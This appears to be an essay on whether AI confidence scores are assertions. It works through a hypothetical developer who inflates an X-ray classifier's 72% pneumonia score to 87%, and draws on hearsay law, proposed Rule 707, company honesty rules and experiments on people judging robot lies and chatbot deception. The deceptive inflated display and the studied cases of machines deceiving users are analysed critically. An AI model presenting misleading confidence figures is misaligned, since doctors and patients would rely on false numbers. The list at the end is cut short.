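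The chatbot's "I am 87% confident this is pneumonia" is harder to classify, because the doctor has to understand a sentence as well as read a number that varies with the film. Freiman (2023) rejects both instrument-based belief and testimony as models for what people learn from conversational AI. He rejects the first because it concerns signs and indicators, not content expressed in natural language. The remark about sun cream shows that people can understand a sentence and still use it merely as evidence. But the chatbot's sentence has the form of a reply to the doctor's question, and she can ask the chatbot for reasons, even if it can't explain the figure. The instrument account therefore fits the number better than the sentence around it.

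An output with all three marks might still be an assertion of some kind. Moran describes a student who, in an exam, gives the causes of the American Civil War as taught in lectures, without believing the account. Moran thinks the student is making assertions, although the teacher isn't relying on the student for information about the war. Graham adds that young children tell people where their toys are, though they rarely take on the responsibilities that Moran describes. So even if the label doesn't count as telling in Moran's sense, it might be another kind of assertion.

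The second mark would be decisive if assertion required the intentions that Grice describes. In *A Gricean Account of Assertion*, David Austin (2020) builds a definition on Grice's ideas by starting from the clearest cases and using the resulting theory to settle the doubtful ones. On this approach, the student's answers would not be a counterexample without further argument.

### The photograph and the drawing

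Grice illustrates the role of intention with two cases. A man shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X, or he draws a picture of the same scene and shows Mr. X that. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if the man had left it in the room by accident. The drawing would do so only if Mr. X thought the man was trying to inform him, and not just doodling. Grice concludes that the man meant something by the drawing but not by the photograph.

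In *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, Petroff discusses Moran's example from Michelangelo Antonioni's film *Blow-Up*. A photographer takes pictures of a couple in a park and later finds what seems to be the man's corpse in one of them. The picture is evidence of a death although the photographer neither noticed a body nor meant to show one. If he had drawn the corpse instead, the drawing's value as evidence would depend on what he believed and intended. Similarly, Abell says in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs* that we might doubt that the strange animals in zoologists' old drawings existed, but be convinced by photographs of Tasmanian tigers.

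The untouched 72% is like the photograph, because it depends on the film and would be just as informative if a doctor came across it by accident. The inflated 87% might seem more like the drawing. The extra 15 points come from what the developer thinks about doctors, not from the film, just as the details of a drawing come from what the artist thinks. If the comparison holds, the adjustment turned a reading into a statement, and the developer may have lied.

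But the drawing convinces Mr. X only if he recognises that the man wants him to believe something, whereas the inflated score works only if doctors don't recognise what the developer is doing, because they would otherwise allow for the extra points. Grice has an example closer to the inflated score, in which someone leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect the owner. Grice denies that the handkerchief, or leaving it there, means anything in the nonnatural sense.

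This reasoning does not excuse liars, who hide only that they disbelieve what they say. They openly present themselves as informing somebody, and the lie works because the listener recognises this. The developer would be doing the same if the screen read "Our estimate: 87%". But a doctor who sees the bare label may think that the software calculated the number from the film, and the developer exploits that belief.

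Grice distinguishes a spontaneous frown, which is a natural sign of displeasure, from a deliberate one, which a person can use to convey displeasure. Someone could also fake a spontaneous frown. The inflated score is like the fake, because the developer wants doctors to take it for an ordinary output of the software.

### Rigging a gauge

Suppose a car dealer winds an odometer back from 120,000 miles to 60,000, and a buyer believes the reading. The dealer has deceived the buyer without telling them anything. If the buyer asks about the mileage and the dealer answers "Sixty thousand", the dealer has also lied. The tampered odometer is still a gauge, and its false reading isn't the dealer's statement. On the instrument account, the inflated label is like the altered odometer, and the published claim is like the dealer's answer.

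People may resent this kind of deception as much as a lie. Suppose Kant notices that his neighbours set their clocks by his walk and are always late for work, so he starts leaving ten minutes early. They now arrive on time, and he hasn't told them anything false. If they find out, they could fairly complain that he manipulated them, even though he did it for their own good. People can therefore betray others' reliance without saying anything, so Fricker's contrast between disappointment and betrayal can't show by itself whether someone has made an assertion.

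The comparison between the label and the odometer is flawed. The dealer tampered with one car, but the developer changed how the system converts every raw number into a percentage, which is more like printing the wrong numbers on a dial. If a thermometer maker prints "39" at the height the mercury reaches at 37 degrees, it seems natural to say the maker has put a false statement on the glass.

A defender of the instrument account can accept that the maker made a false general claim about how to read the thermometer when selling it. It doesn't follow that the maker asserts something new each time a parent takes a child's temperature. Similarly, the developer makes a false claim in the documentation about its scores as a whole, but that doesn't mean the developer asserts anything about a particular patient.

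### Instruments that draw conclusions

A more serious objection is that an X-ray program also draws a conclusion from what it measures. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes how AI changes scientific instruments. Traditional theories of measurement assume that an instrument converts what it detects into a number by a fixed method based on physics, and that scientists then interpret the result. AI systems learn the conversion from examples, often without an explicit physical model. The choice of training data and training goal becomes part of the measuring procedure, so two systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways.

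A confidence score is therefore less like a photograph than it seemed. Abell notes that detectives consult photographs because they let people find details that are easy to overlook. A doctor can return to an X-ray and notice a broken rib that nobody was looking for, but can't find one in a score of 72%. The score is more like a conclusion about the X-ray than a photograph itself.

An instrument can depend on inference without asserting anything. Even a mercury thermometer needed someone to work out how far mercury expands with each degree and mark the glass accordingly. Žliobaitė argues that AI blurs the line between instruments and the people who use them, but she doesn't attribute intentions or understanding to it. She says AI instruments cannot take responsibility for endorsing claims. By contrast, people in a large scientific collaboration divide the reasoning among themselves but can,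 at least in principle, defend the claims they put their names to.

The objection does raise doubts about whether a score varies reliably with what it is supposed to measure. Mercury expands in the same way in every clinic, but a relation a program learned from one group of patients may not hold for another. Validation can show that the scores are accurate for patients like those in the study, but not whether they will be accurate elsewhere. The tuberculosis scores from Chhattisgarh had this problem.

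A single number can also hide why a system is uncertain. A score of 72% might reflect a blurred film, a kind of patient missing from the training data or a badly chosen model. A doctor could retake a blurred film, but can't tell from the score alone that blur is the problem. Žliobaitė also warns that people may let the number replace their own judgment, as critics say scientists have done with thresholds for statistical significance.

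These are reasons to be careful about calling a score a good reading. They don't show that a speaker is asserting the score, because an instrument that is reliable only in some settings still produces readings.

### What the developer would still owe

If the instrument account is right, someone can honestly show an 87% score for pneumonia without believing that the patient is 87% likely to have it, and nobody has to retract an accurate 72% when the patient turns out to be healthy. The developer still has duties, because it sells the system to people who will rely on it when treating patients. Similarly, a petrol station with inaccurate pumps wrongs its customers even if a pump's display asserts nothing.

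1. **Accuracy.** The scores should match the frequencies they are supposed to show, among the patients for whom the hospital uses them. Since a learned system may behave differently with new patients or after an update, one study before the sale is not enough.

2. **Disclosure.** The developer should tell users about adjustments such as the added 1. Žliobaitė also asks for the scope, assumptions and limits of AI instruments to be made explicit, as far as people need them to judge the results. For the hospital's system, that would include which patients the developer tested it on.

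3. **Not deceiving.** This is separate from accuracy, because an accurate display can mislead. For example, a doctor who doesn't know that AI-Rad Companion hides low-scoring findings might take an empty screen to mean that it found nothing at all.

If the invented developer told doctors the rule for inflating the score, the plan would largely fail, because they could work back to 72% and give it as little weight as before. Similarly, a household that keeps its kitchen clock ten minutes fast deceives nobody, because everyone who lives there knows, but they may also learn to subtract the ten minutes. The developer could instead show 72% and tell doctors that they tend to give such scores too little weight. That might work less well than inflating the score, but it wouldn't depend on keeping doctors ignorant.

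The developer's good motive doesn't remove the duty not to deceive. Even if the doctor ends up with the right estimate of the chance of pneumonia, the doctor will also falsely believe that the system calculated 87%.

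## How courts and AI developers classify machine outputs

American judges often have to decide whether a machine's output is a person's assertion, because the answer determines which rules of evidence apply. AI companies face a similar question when they write rules about what their models may output.

### The hearsay rule

The hearsay rule generally stops a party from proving something by reporting what someone said about it outside the courtroom. Suppose a lawyer tries to prove that a patient had pneumonia by having a nurse testify, "Dr Lee told me it was pneumonia." Dr Lee isn't there to take an oath or answer questions, so the jury can't easily tell whether Dr Lee lied, misread the X-ray or misremembered it. The rule has many exceptions, and it doesn't apply if the lawyer only wants to show that somebody had warned the nurse.

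Only a "statement" can be hearsay. The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as "a person's oral assertion, written assertion, or nonverbal conduct", and conduct such as a nod counts only if the person intended it as an assertion. A machine isn't a person, so its output usually isn't hearsay.

### A tack on a map

The leading example is a 2015 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Border Patrol agents had arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border on a dark night in January 2003, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He testified that he was still in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions, and that the agents must have crossed the border by accident. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest with a GPS device. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital "tack", labelled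 with those coordinates, clearly north of the border.

The defence lawyer could ask the agent whether she had recorded the coordinates accurately. But the agent hadn't made the image or the tack, and nobody testified about where they came from. The lawyer objected that the image and the tack were both hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), Judge Kozinski wrote that a Google Earth image, like any photograph, makes no assertion, but that a labelled marker on it does. A dot with a town's name beside it, for example, asserts that the town is there. If a person had placed and labelled the tack in this case, it would have been "classic hearsay", like an X drawn on a paper map with the words "hidden treasure". To check, the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth, and an identical tack appeared. They concluded that the software had placed the tack. Because the program rather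 than a person had made the assertion, it didn't count as a statement and so couldn't be hearsay. The conviction stood, and Kozinski cited five other federal appeals courts that had also held that machine statements aren't hearsay.

The court said that the tack was an assertion by a program. This is only weak support for the view that software can assert things, because the tack would not have been hearsay even if it had asserted nothing.

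The bare label "Pneumonia 87%" is more like the tack than the satellite image. The agent typed in the coordinates but did not work out where the tack would go, just as a technician who loads an X-ray does not work out the score. By Kozinski's reasoning, neither the label nor the chatbot's "I am 87% confident" would be hearsay. But people wrote the developer's published claim, so the hearsay rule would apply if a patient sued the hospital and the hospital offered that claim to prove that the label was reliable.

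The invented developer's adjustment is harder to classify. Kozinski mentions that someone could place a tack by hand and label it with the wrong coordinates. The developer did something similar by applying a formula to every film. But nobody sets the score for a particular film by hand, so a court would probably still treat the 87% as the program's output. Kozinski leaves tampering and malfunction to the authentication rules, which may require a party to show that a machine is reliable and correctly calibrated. A lawyer who suspected that the score was too high would have to object under those rules. Lizarraga-Tirado's lawyer did not object on that ground.

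### Roth on the credibility of machines

Courts have reached different results. In 2008 a Delaware court excluded MapQuest's driving estimates as hearsay. Roth's *Machine Testimony* cites that decision as an example of courts forcing machine outputs into categories that don't fit them. Some courts treat the outputs as hearsay, some as physical evidence, and some as part of the method behind a human expert's opinion.

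Roth argues that many machine outputs make claims, and that jurors need help judging the source's credibility. Lawyers traditionally worry about a human source's insincerity, ambiguity, memory loss and misperception. A machine has no dishonest character and doesn't forget. Roth instead lists three "black box dangers": a machine may be false by design, inarticulate or analytically unsound.

A machine is false by design if its programming leads it to produce a falsehood, whether a person wrote the faulty instruction or the system learned it from data. This is the closest item on Roth's list to insincerity, but it can happen without anyone being insincere. The hypothetical developer's rule is an example if "87%" means a frequency, and it would still be one if an engineer had added the 1 by mistake. A score is inarticulate if doctors can't tell what it is a percentage of. A program is analytically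 unsound if it misreads films from a new hospital because the patients there are different.

Roth calls these outputs "conveyances" rather than assertions because in hearsay law an assertion requires an intention to assert. The category is broad enough to include cameras, pendulum clocks and software that interprets DNA. A machine's credibility can therefore need testing whether or not its output is an assertion, and a lawyer can't avoid hard questions about a score by calling it a mere reading.

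Some courts and scholars say that the real source of a machine's claim is its programmer. Roth replies that the programmer may share responsibility but isn't the only source. An expert's opinion depends on teachers, colleagues and textbooks, but it is still the expert's own. One weakness of this comparison is that an X-ray classifier, unlike an expert, doesn't decide whether to accept what it was taught. The comparison also fits the underlying 72% better than the 15 points the developer added.

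Roth doesn't want a general ban on machine evidence like the one on hearsay. A program can't take an oath, and courts often turned to machines because human witnesses were unreliable. Roth's proposed remedies include testing software before anyone uses it, and letting the other side run it before trial with different inputs, much as lawyers put hypothetical cases to an expert. Roth would sometimes also let the other side see the source code or the machine's earlier outputs. With such access, a patient's lawyer could run the hospital's system on a thousand films with known diagnoses and find that labels marked 87% were right only 72% of the time.

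### A DNA program's likelihood ratio

Courts already admit numbers from programs that interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. The usual output is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the laboratory results are on two hypotheses:

LR = P(results | the suspect contributed) / P(results | a stranger contributed instead).

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did. It doesn't mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed. To get the odds that the suspect contributed, a juror has to multiply the ratio by the odds that the rest of the evidence supports. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10,000, the DNA raises them to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. If the other evidence leaves the odds even, the DNA raises them to 1,000 to 1, or about 99.9%.

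All three of Roth's dangers can arise here. Jurors may misunderstand what the ratio means. The program may calculate the ratio for two contributors when the sample had three. Someone may also have built in an adjustment. For example, multiplying the ratio by e, as the hypothetical developer's rule does with the odds, would turn a likelihood ratio of 1,000 into 2,718.

Nobody can cross-examine the program about this, but its results can reveal it. Suppose testers run the program many times on people who did not contribute to the samples. Each possible result r turns up with probability P(r | stranger), so the average ratio is

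Σ P(r | stranger) × P(r | suspect) / P(r | stranger) = Σ P(r | suspect) = 1,

provided that a stranger could have produced any of the results. If the average is 1, then at most 1 in 1,000 of these people can get a ratio of 1,000 or more. After the adjustment the average would be 2.72. Testers would need a great many runs to measure it well, because a few very large ratios can dominate the average.

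An analyst who tells a jury that the ratio is 1,000 has clearly asserted something. But Roth warns that experts often just read out what a machine has produced. Their testimony can then make it look as if someone has examined the number, even though no one has scrutinized the program. Proxy accounts of chatbots describe the reverse case, in which a machine speaks for a person.

### Proposed Rule 707

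Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness who relies on software must give testimony that helps the jury, rests on sufficient data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. But a party might offer the software's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial-recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to that witness. The committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably wouldn't help, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

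The committee therefore drafted a new Rule 707. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions one of the committee's examples, a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. A patient who wanted to use "Pneumonia 87%" in this way would first have to persuade the judge that the system was reliable. According to Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

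Draft Rule 707 exempted "simple scientific instruments", and the committee's explanatory note listed a mercury thermometer as an example (American Association for Justice, *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence*, 2026). The draft therefore separated thermometers from AI diagnoses based on how simple the device was and whether its output was the sort of conclusion that people normally get from an expert, not on whether anyone was asserting anything.

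By the deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad and the exemption too vague. Some feared the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Others said the rule was premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

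On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule yet. A revised draft covers "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The draft drops the exemption for simple instruments, which is less necessary under the narrower definition because a device like a mercury thermometer does not make predictions. It excludes facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. The party offering AI evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation studies, could be enough.

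At the meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal defender, said software that only copies a phone's contents may need no expert. But using an AI tool to find patterns in those contents or infer relationships between people produces an opinion, she said, and that calls for more scrutiny. An AI confidence score for an X-ray is like that inference, while the X-ray image itself is like the phone copy. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. Asking those questions would have exposed the problem with the tuberculosis scores in Chhattisgarh, which meant very different things at different clinics.

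The Department of Justice said it would prefer no Rule 707, because judges can already require experts. Roth, who has advised the committee on the rule, answered that a judge can currently admit a program's analytical conclusion through an ordinary witness without any of the scrutiny an expert would face. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

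The committee took up AI again in the autumn. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that it met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes, which are the subject of a separate draft rule. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ had urged it to consider whether a jury can properly test AI evidence that meets the standard for admission if there is no expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

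The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead widen the definition of hearsay, which now covers a witness repeating what another person said, to include statements by AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports his point that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Under Bellin's proposal, many AI statements would still be admissible through the hearsay rule's exceptions.

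Bellin's proposal doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT can really assert anything. Lawmakers can treat two things alike because the same safeguards suit both, just as they treat companies as persons for some purposes. But a wider definition would need to settle what counts as a statement by AI. ChatGPT's accusation would surely count, but a percentage beside an X-ray might be either a statement or a measurement. Courts would have to decide which, a question they can now avoid because the current definition says "person".

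### Honesty rules for AI

In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed in *Truthful AI* that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". They defined these as statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. They distinguished truthfulness, which is avoiding falsehoods, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. The law on human lies, as in perjury and fraud, usually depends on what the speaker knew or intended, which they thought would be hard to establish for an AI. Under their proposal, someone would have to judge which statements were false, and they recognised that governments might abuse this power to censor.

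Under this standard, there is no need to show that the chatbot had a hidden credence of 72% when it reported 87%. If it tells a doctor that 87 in 100 such films show pneumonia, and the figure in the system's own records is 72, that is a negligent falsehood whatever the chatbot believes. Reporting 72% would not be one, even if the patient turned out to be healthy. The standard removes the need to prove an intention to deceive, but it applies only to statements and doesn't settle whether a bare label states anything.

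Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its general-access Claude models, relies more openly on the idea of assertion. Its honesty norms govern sincere assertions, so what Claude writes when a user asks it to play a character or argue one side of a debate doesn't count as lying. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid creating false impressions with technically true statements, and be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence. These norms show which outputs Anthropic wants to hold to a standard of honesty, but they don't show that Claude makes sincere assertions.

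Calibration and transparency can conflict. Suppose a model's internal state amounts to 93% confidence in a certain kind of answer, but those answers are right 70% of the time. Reporting 93% would be transparent but badly calibrated, while reporting 70% would be calibrated but misrepresent the model's state. A person who learned of this record would normally become less confident, which would remove the conflict. A model given the record may be able to do the same, but many models don't have access to it.

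OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. The 2025 version told models not to mislead users by saying things they know to be untrue or withholding information that would change the user's understanding. It also ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong.

The ranking alone doesn't determine how a model should answer when it is 72% likely to be right. Suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 points. A confident answer then averages 0.44 points and a hedged one 0.22, so the model should sound confident. If a confident wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 1, the confident answer averages −0.12 and hedging is better. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's order. The model could avoid the choice by giving a calibrated percentage, in this case "72%".

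### Numbers that the interface computes

These honesty rules govern how a model behaves, so they clearly apply to a number the model writes. If the hospital's chatbot ran on Claude and had the 72% estimate available, Anthropic's rules would forbid it from writing "I am 87% confident", even if the developer told it to. Businesses that build on Claude can give it another name and restrict what it talks about, but they may not make it deceive users.

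If the chatbot receives only the adjusted figure, it might pass on 87% in good faith. A chatbot that follows the rule on transparency should still prefer "The X-ray program gives 87%", which would be true, to "I am 87% confident", which would present the program's figure as the chatbot's own.

The rules don't naturally extend to a percentage that the interface calculates and displays, because the model didn't write it. A company could therefore train a chatbot to be honest and still show an inflated score beside its replies. The rules fit the X-ray classifier even less, because it writes no sentences and follows no instructions about honesty.

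Draft Rule 707 would cover the interface's number, whether or not a language model wrote it, because the rule would apply to any AI system's output. But it would apply only when someone offered the number as evidence in a federal trial without an expert. To protect doctors who read the screen every day, a company would need a rule for its own staff, such as a ban on changing a displayed probability without telling users. The hypothetical developer could then have broken the company's honesty rules, even if the software could not.

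## How people take a probability shown by a machine

Judges and AI companies can define "statement" for their own purposes, but a doctor who sees "Pneumonia 87%" has no such definition, and only experiments can show how people take the number. Researchers have asked people whether a machine lied, and have measured how much people rely on the confidence a machine expresses. Nobody seems to have tested the hypothetical developer's adjustment by showing people the same inflated number in different forms and asking whether anyone lied.

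### When people say that a robot lied

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave American participants a short story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want visitors, so he answers, "The manager is currently not in the hotel." Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In one version, the manager was in her office. In another, she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his answer was true.

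Kneer analysed the answers of 333 people. When the statement was false, 92% said Ken had lied, both for the human and for the robot. When it was true by accident, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot. That difference was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read the true versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 11 points, Kneer would have needed about 270 people in each group. Participants blamed the robot as much as the human.

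People seem to judge whether a statement is a lie mainly by what the speaker believes. When Ken's statement was true, fewer than 20% of participants thought he had actually deceived the guest, but most still called it a lie. Anyone who judged the inflated score the same way would call it a lie even if the patient turned out to have pneumonia. An intention to deceive may matter less. When the statement was false, about 10% more participants said Ken lied than said he meant to deceive, so a good motive may not stop people from saying a developer lied.

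But the story tells participants what Ken thinks, and Ken answers a question with a full sentence. With a confidence score, it is in doubt whether the machine believes anything or is stating anything. The experiment shows that people will call a machine's statement a lie once they have read that the machine believes the opposite, but not that they would take a percentage beside an X-ray as a statement. People also say that the camera never lies, so their use of the word wouldn't settle what lying is.

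Kneer asked only about Ken, so participants couldn't answer that the robot's makers had lied. This matters because Kneer warns that people who blame a machine may blame the humans behind it too little, an effect found in an earlier experiment by Kneer and Michael Stuart. The chatbot's "I am 87% confident" might therefore protect the developer better than the bare label does, because doctors could blame the chatbot instead.

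A later study, led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University, asked about deception more broadly. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read one of three stories, in which a robot said something false about the outside world, hid a capacity, or gave signs of a capacity or internal state it lacked. Participants recognised all three as deceptive and disapproved most of hiding a capacity. Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie, would we be okay with it?* (2024) reports that 58% thought the lie about the outside world was justified. Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, explains that the robot told this lie to spare someone pain.

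The hypothetical developer also means well, and "Pneumonia 87%" is about the patient, so people might be lenient about that score. Participants on average did not approve of a robot that gives signs of a state it lacks, and "I am 87% confident" is closer to that case. But a robot can deceive by hiding a capacity, without stating anything, so ratings of deception can't show what people count as an assertion.

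Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people and interviewed 12 about deceptive answers from ChatGPT. People's views on who was responsible varied with their education and with how often they thought they had come across such answers. Users became more cautious afterwards, as drivers do when they discover that their fuel gauge sticks.

### Stricter standards for chatbots

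Kneer now leads NIHAI, an international project on what people expect from conversations with AI. The University of Graz's *Kommunikation zwischen Mensch und Maschine* describes a preliminary study in which more than 3,000 people imagined asking at an airport counter where the flight to Paris leaves from and being told "Gate 42". If the person at the counter was guessing, most participants disliked the answer, even if it was right. If the person gave that answer because the flight normally leaves from there, participants counted the communication as successful even when the gate had changed. From a chatbot, they accepted only completely correct answers.

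The lenient half of this result fits earlier research on people. In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili review the experiments and conclude that people do not expect speakers to make only true assertions. This conclusion counts against the knowledge norm as a description of ordinary expectations.

There are two possible explanations for the strict half. People may judge a chatbot as they judge an instrument like a clock, which is wrong when it shows the wrong time, whatever the reason. Or they may regard it as a speaker but hold it to a higher standard, as they would an air traffic controller compared with a friend. The airport study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and its chatbot gave the gate without a probability. An answer of "Gate 42, 87%" would have been more useful here, because participants would have had to decide whether a gate change made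 it wrong.

HERA's *NIHAI*, a progress report on the project, lists further studies comparing norms of assertion for chatbots and people as in preparation. The finished work includes experiments by Kürthy and Kneer on fake news. People were more likely to call a story fake if it was false, and also if it deceived them about its source, sometimes even when its content was true. The inflated score also misleads doctors about where the number came from, so they might object to it even if 87% happened to be right.

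### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, came close to comparing a speaker's report with an impersonal notice. They gave 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine and let everyone search the internet. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from "AI System A", an invented search engine that was wrong on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group and "It's not clear, but it seems" for the other.

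| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 3.80 | 3.36 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | | | 74.2% |

The first-person group differed significantly from the group with plain answers on all four measures, and the impersonal group on none. However, when Kim and colleagues compared the two wordings directly, only willingness to use the AI differed significantly, so the results don't establish that people listen to an "I" and ignore a notice. Comparing doubtful and plain answers within each group partly suggests the opposite. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% when the doubt was impersonal. When it was in the first person, agreement fell from 79.5%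 to 73.4%, which was not significant.

The participants' explanations are more informative about assertion. Kim and colleagues asked them when and why the system expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed it to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often attributed it to hard questions or conflicting information (51.5%, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group). The answers otherwise contained the same information, so the wording alone seems to have changed what people thought the uncertainty was about. People may likewise take "I am 87% confident" as a report on the system and "Pneumonia 87%" as a report on the evidence.

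A few participants described the system's doubt much as philosophers do. One treated the message expressing doubt as an instrument reading, guessing that the program had "some sort of certainty variable" and added the message when the variable fell below a certain level. Another thought the system expressed doubt "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong", which treats the doubt as a hedge by someone who would otherwise be responsible for the claim. Both participants could have relied on the answers to the same extent.

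The word "I" did not lead participants to rate the system as more human. Average ratings were 3.00 for the first-person group, 3.13 for the impersonal group and 3.07 for plain answers. The impersonal wording was also part of a sentence in the system's reply, so it was not much like a gauge, and no participant saw a percentage.

Participants relied heavily on the system however they regarded it, copying its mistakes as people copy a wrong total from a calculator. On the four questions it got wrong, people who saw its plain answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without it.

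### Confidence in words and in numbers

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, which draws on Kim and colleagues' study, recommends first-person sentences both with a number ("I am 60% confident that…") and without one ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"). The study tested only words, so it can't show whether the number makes the sentence sound more like a report or an instrument reading.

People pick up a model's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with confidence measured from the models themselves. People's confidence was less well calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones less well. When the researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models. Listeners who believed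 a speaker's "I'm fairly sure" would behave this way, but so would people who had merely learned that hesitant wording goes with wrong answers.

In other settings, the wording makes little difference. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that users relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, on average 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

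The closest comparison of displays is *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which tested ways to show how likely a chatbot's answer is to be factually correct. It compared a percentage, a bubble and a verbal label with indicators based on sources. Trust and perceived accuracy differed little between displays, and the differences largely disappeared once participants learned which answers were correct. So a percentage and a label may guide people about equally well. But trust and perceived accuracy could be the same whether people take a display as a claim or as an instrument reading.

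### Relying on a 30% chance of rain

People can also use a probability without agreeing on what it means. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports the survey behind Dawid's rain example. The researchers offered 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York three interpretations of the forecast: rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, which is what meteorologists mean. In all four European cities, people most often chose time as the best interpretation and days as the worst.

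Gigerenzer and colleagues then asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% for those who had chosen days, 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region. These averages are close, even though someone who chooses time or region thinks it will certainly rain at some point or somewhere. The question was hypothetical, but LeClerc, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites studies in which non-experts used probabilities in weather forecasts effectively. Yet in Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, the psychologist Susan Joslyn, whose team questioned 450 students, says that only about half of people know what such a percentage means.

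A hospital could therefore have doctors who all order antibiotics at 80% but disagree about what the 80% refers to. Their similar orders wouldn't show that anyone had asserted something to them, and their disagreement wouldn't show that no one had, because a speaker can make a definite claim that the audience misunderstands. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. This was an assertion that 30–50% of patients would have such a problem, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

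Sometimes even the publisher of a probability is unclear about what it means. The Dutch weather institute's website explained that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, but then listed 30–70% as rain "in some places". The institute would still seem dishonest if it calculated 80% and published 30%. People may therefore think someone has lied with a number even when its meaning is vague.

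### The missing experiment

A direct test would give everyone the invented hospital's case but vary how the number is shown and why it was raised. One group would see a dial with its needle at 87, another the label "Pneumonia 87%", and a third the sentence "I am 87% confident this is pneumonia". All would read that the system had calculated 72%. Half of each group would read that the developer raised the figure so that doctors would give it more weight, and the other half that a programming mistake raised it. The story should not mention what the system "thinks", because Ken's story shows how much that reveals.

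A study of the display would have to describe the system the same way to every participant. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that short videos about what language models are can change which mental capacities people attribute to the models. In a follow-up with 604 people, the videos also had some effect on reliance. A word such as "assistant" in only one version of the description could produce a difference unrelated to the display.

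Participants would then answer five questions:

1. Did anyone lie, and if so, was it the system, the developer or the hospital?
2. Did anyone deceive the doctor?
3. How much blame does each of the three deserve?
4. How far would you trust the next number from this system?
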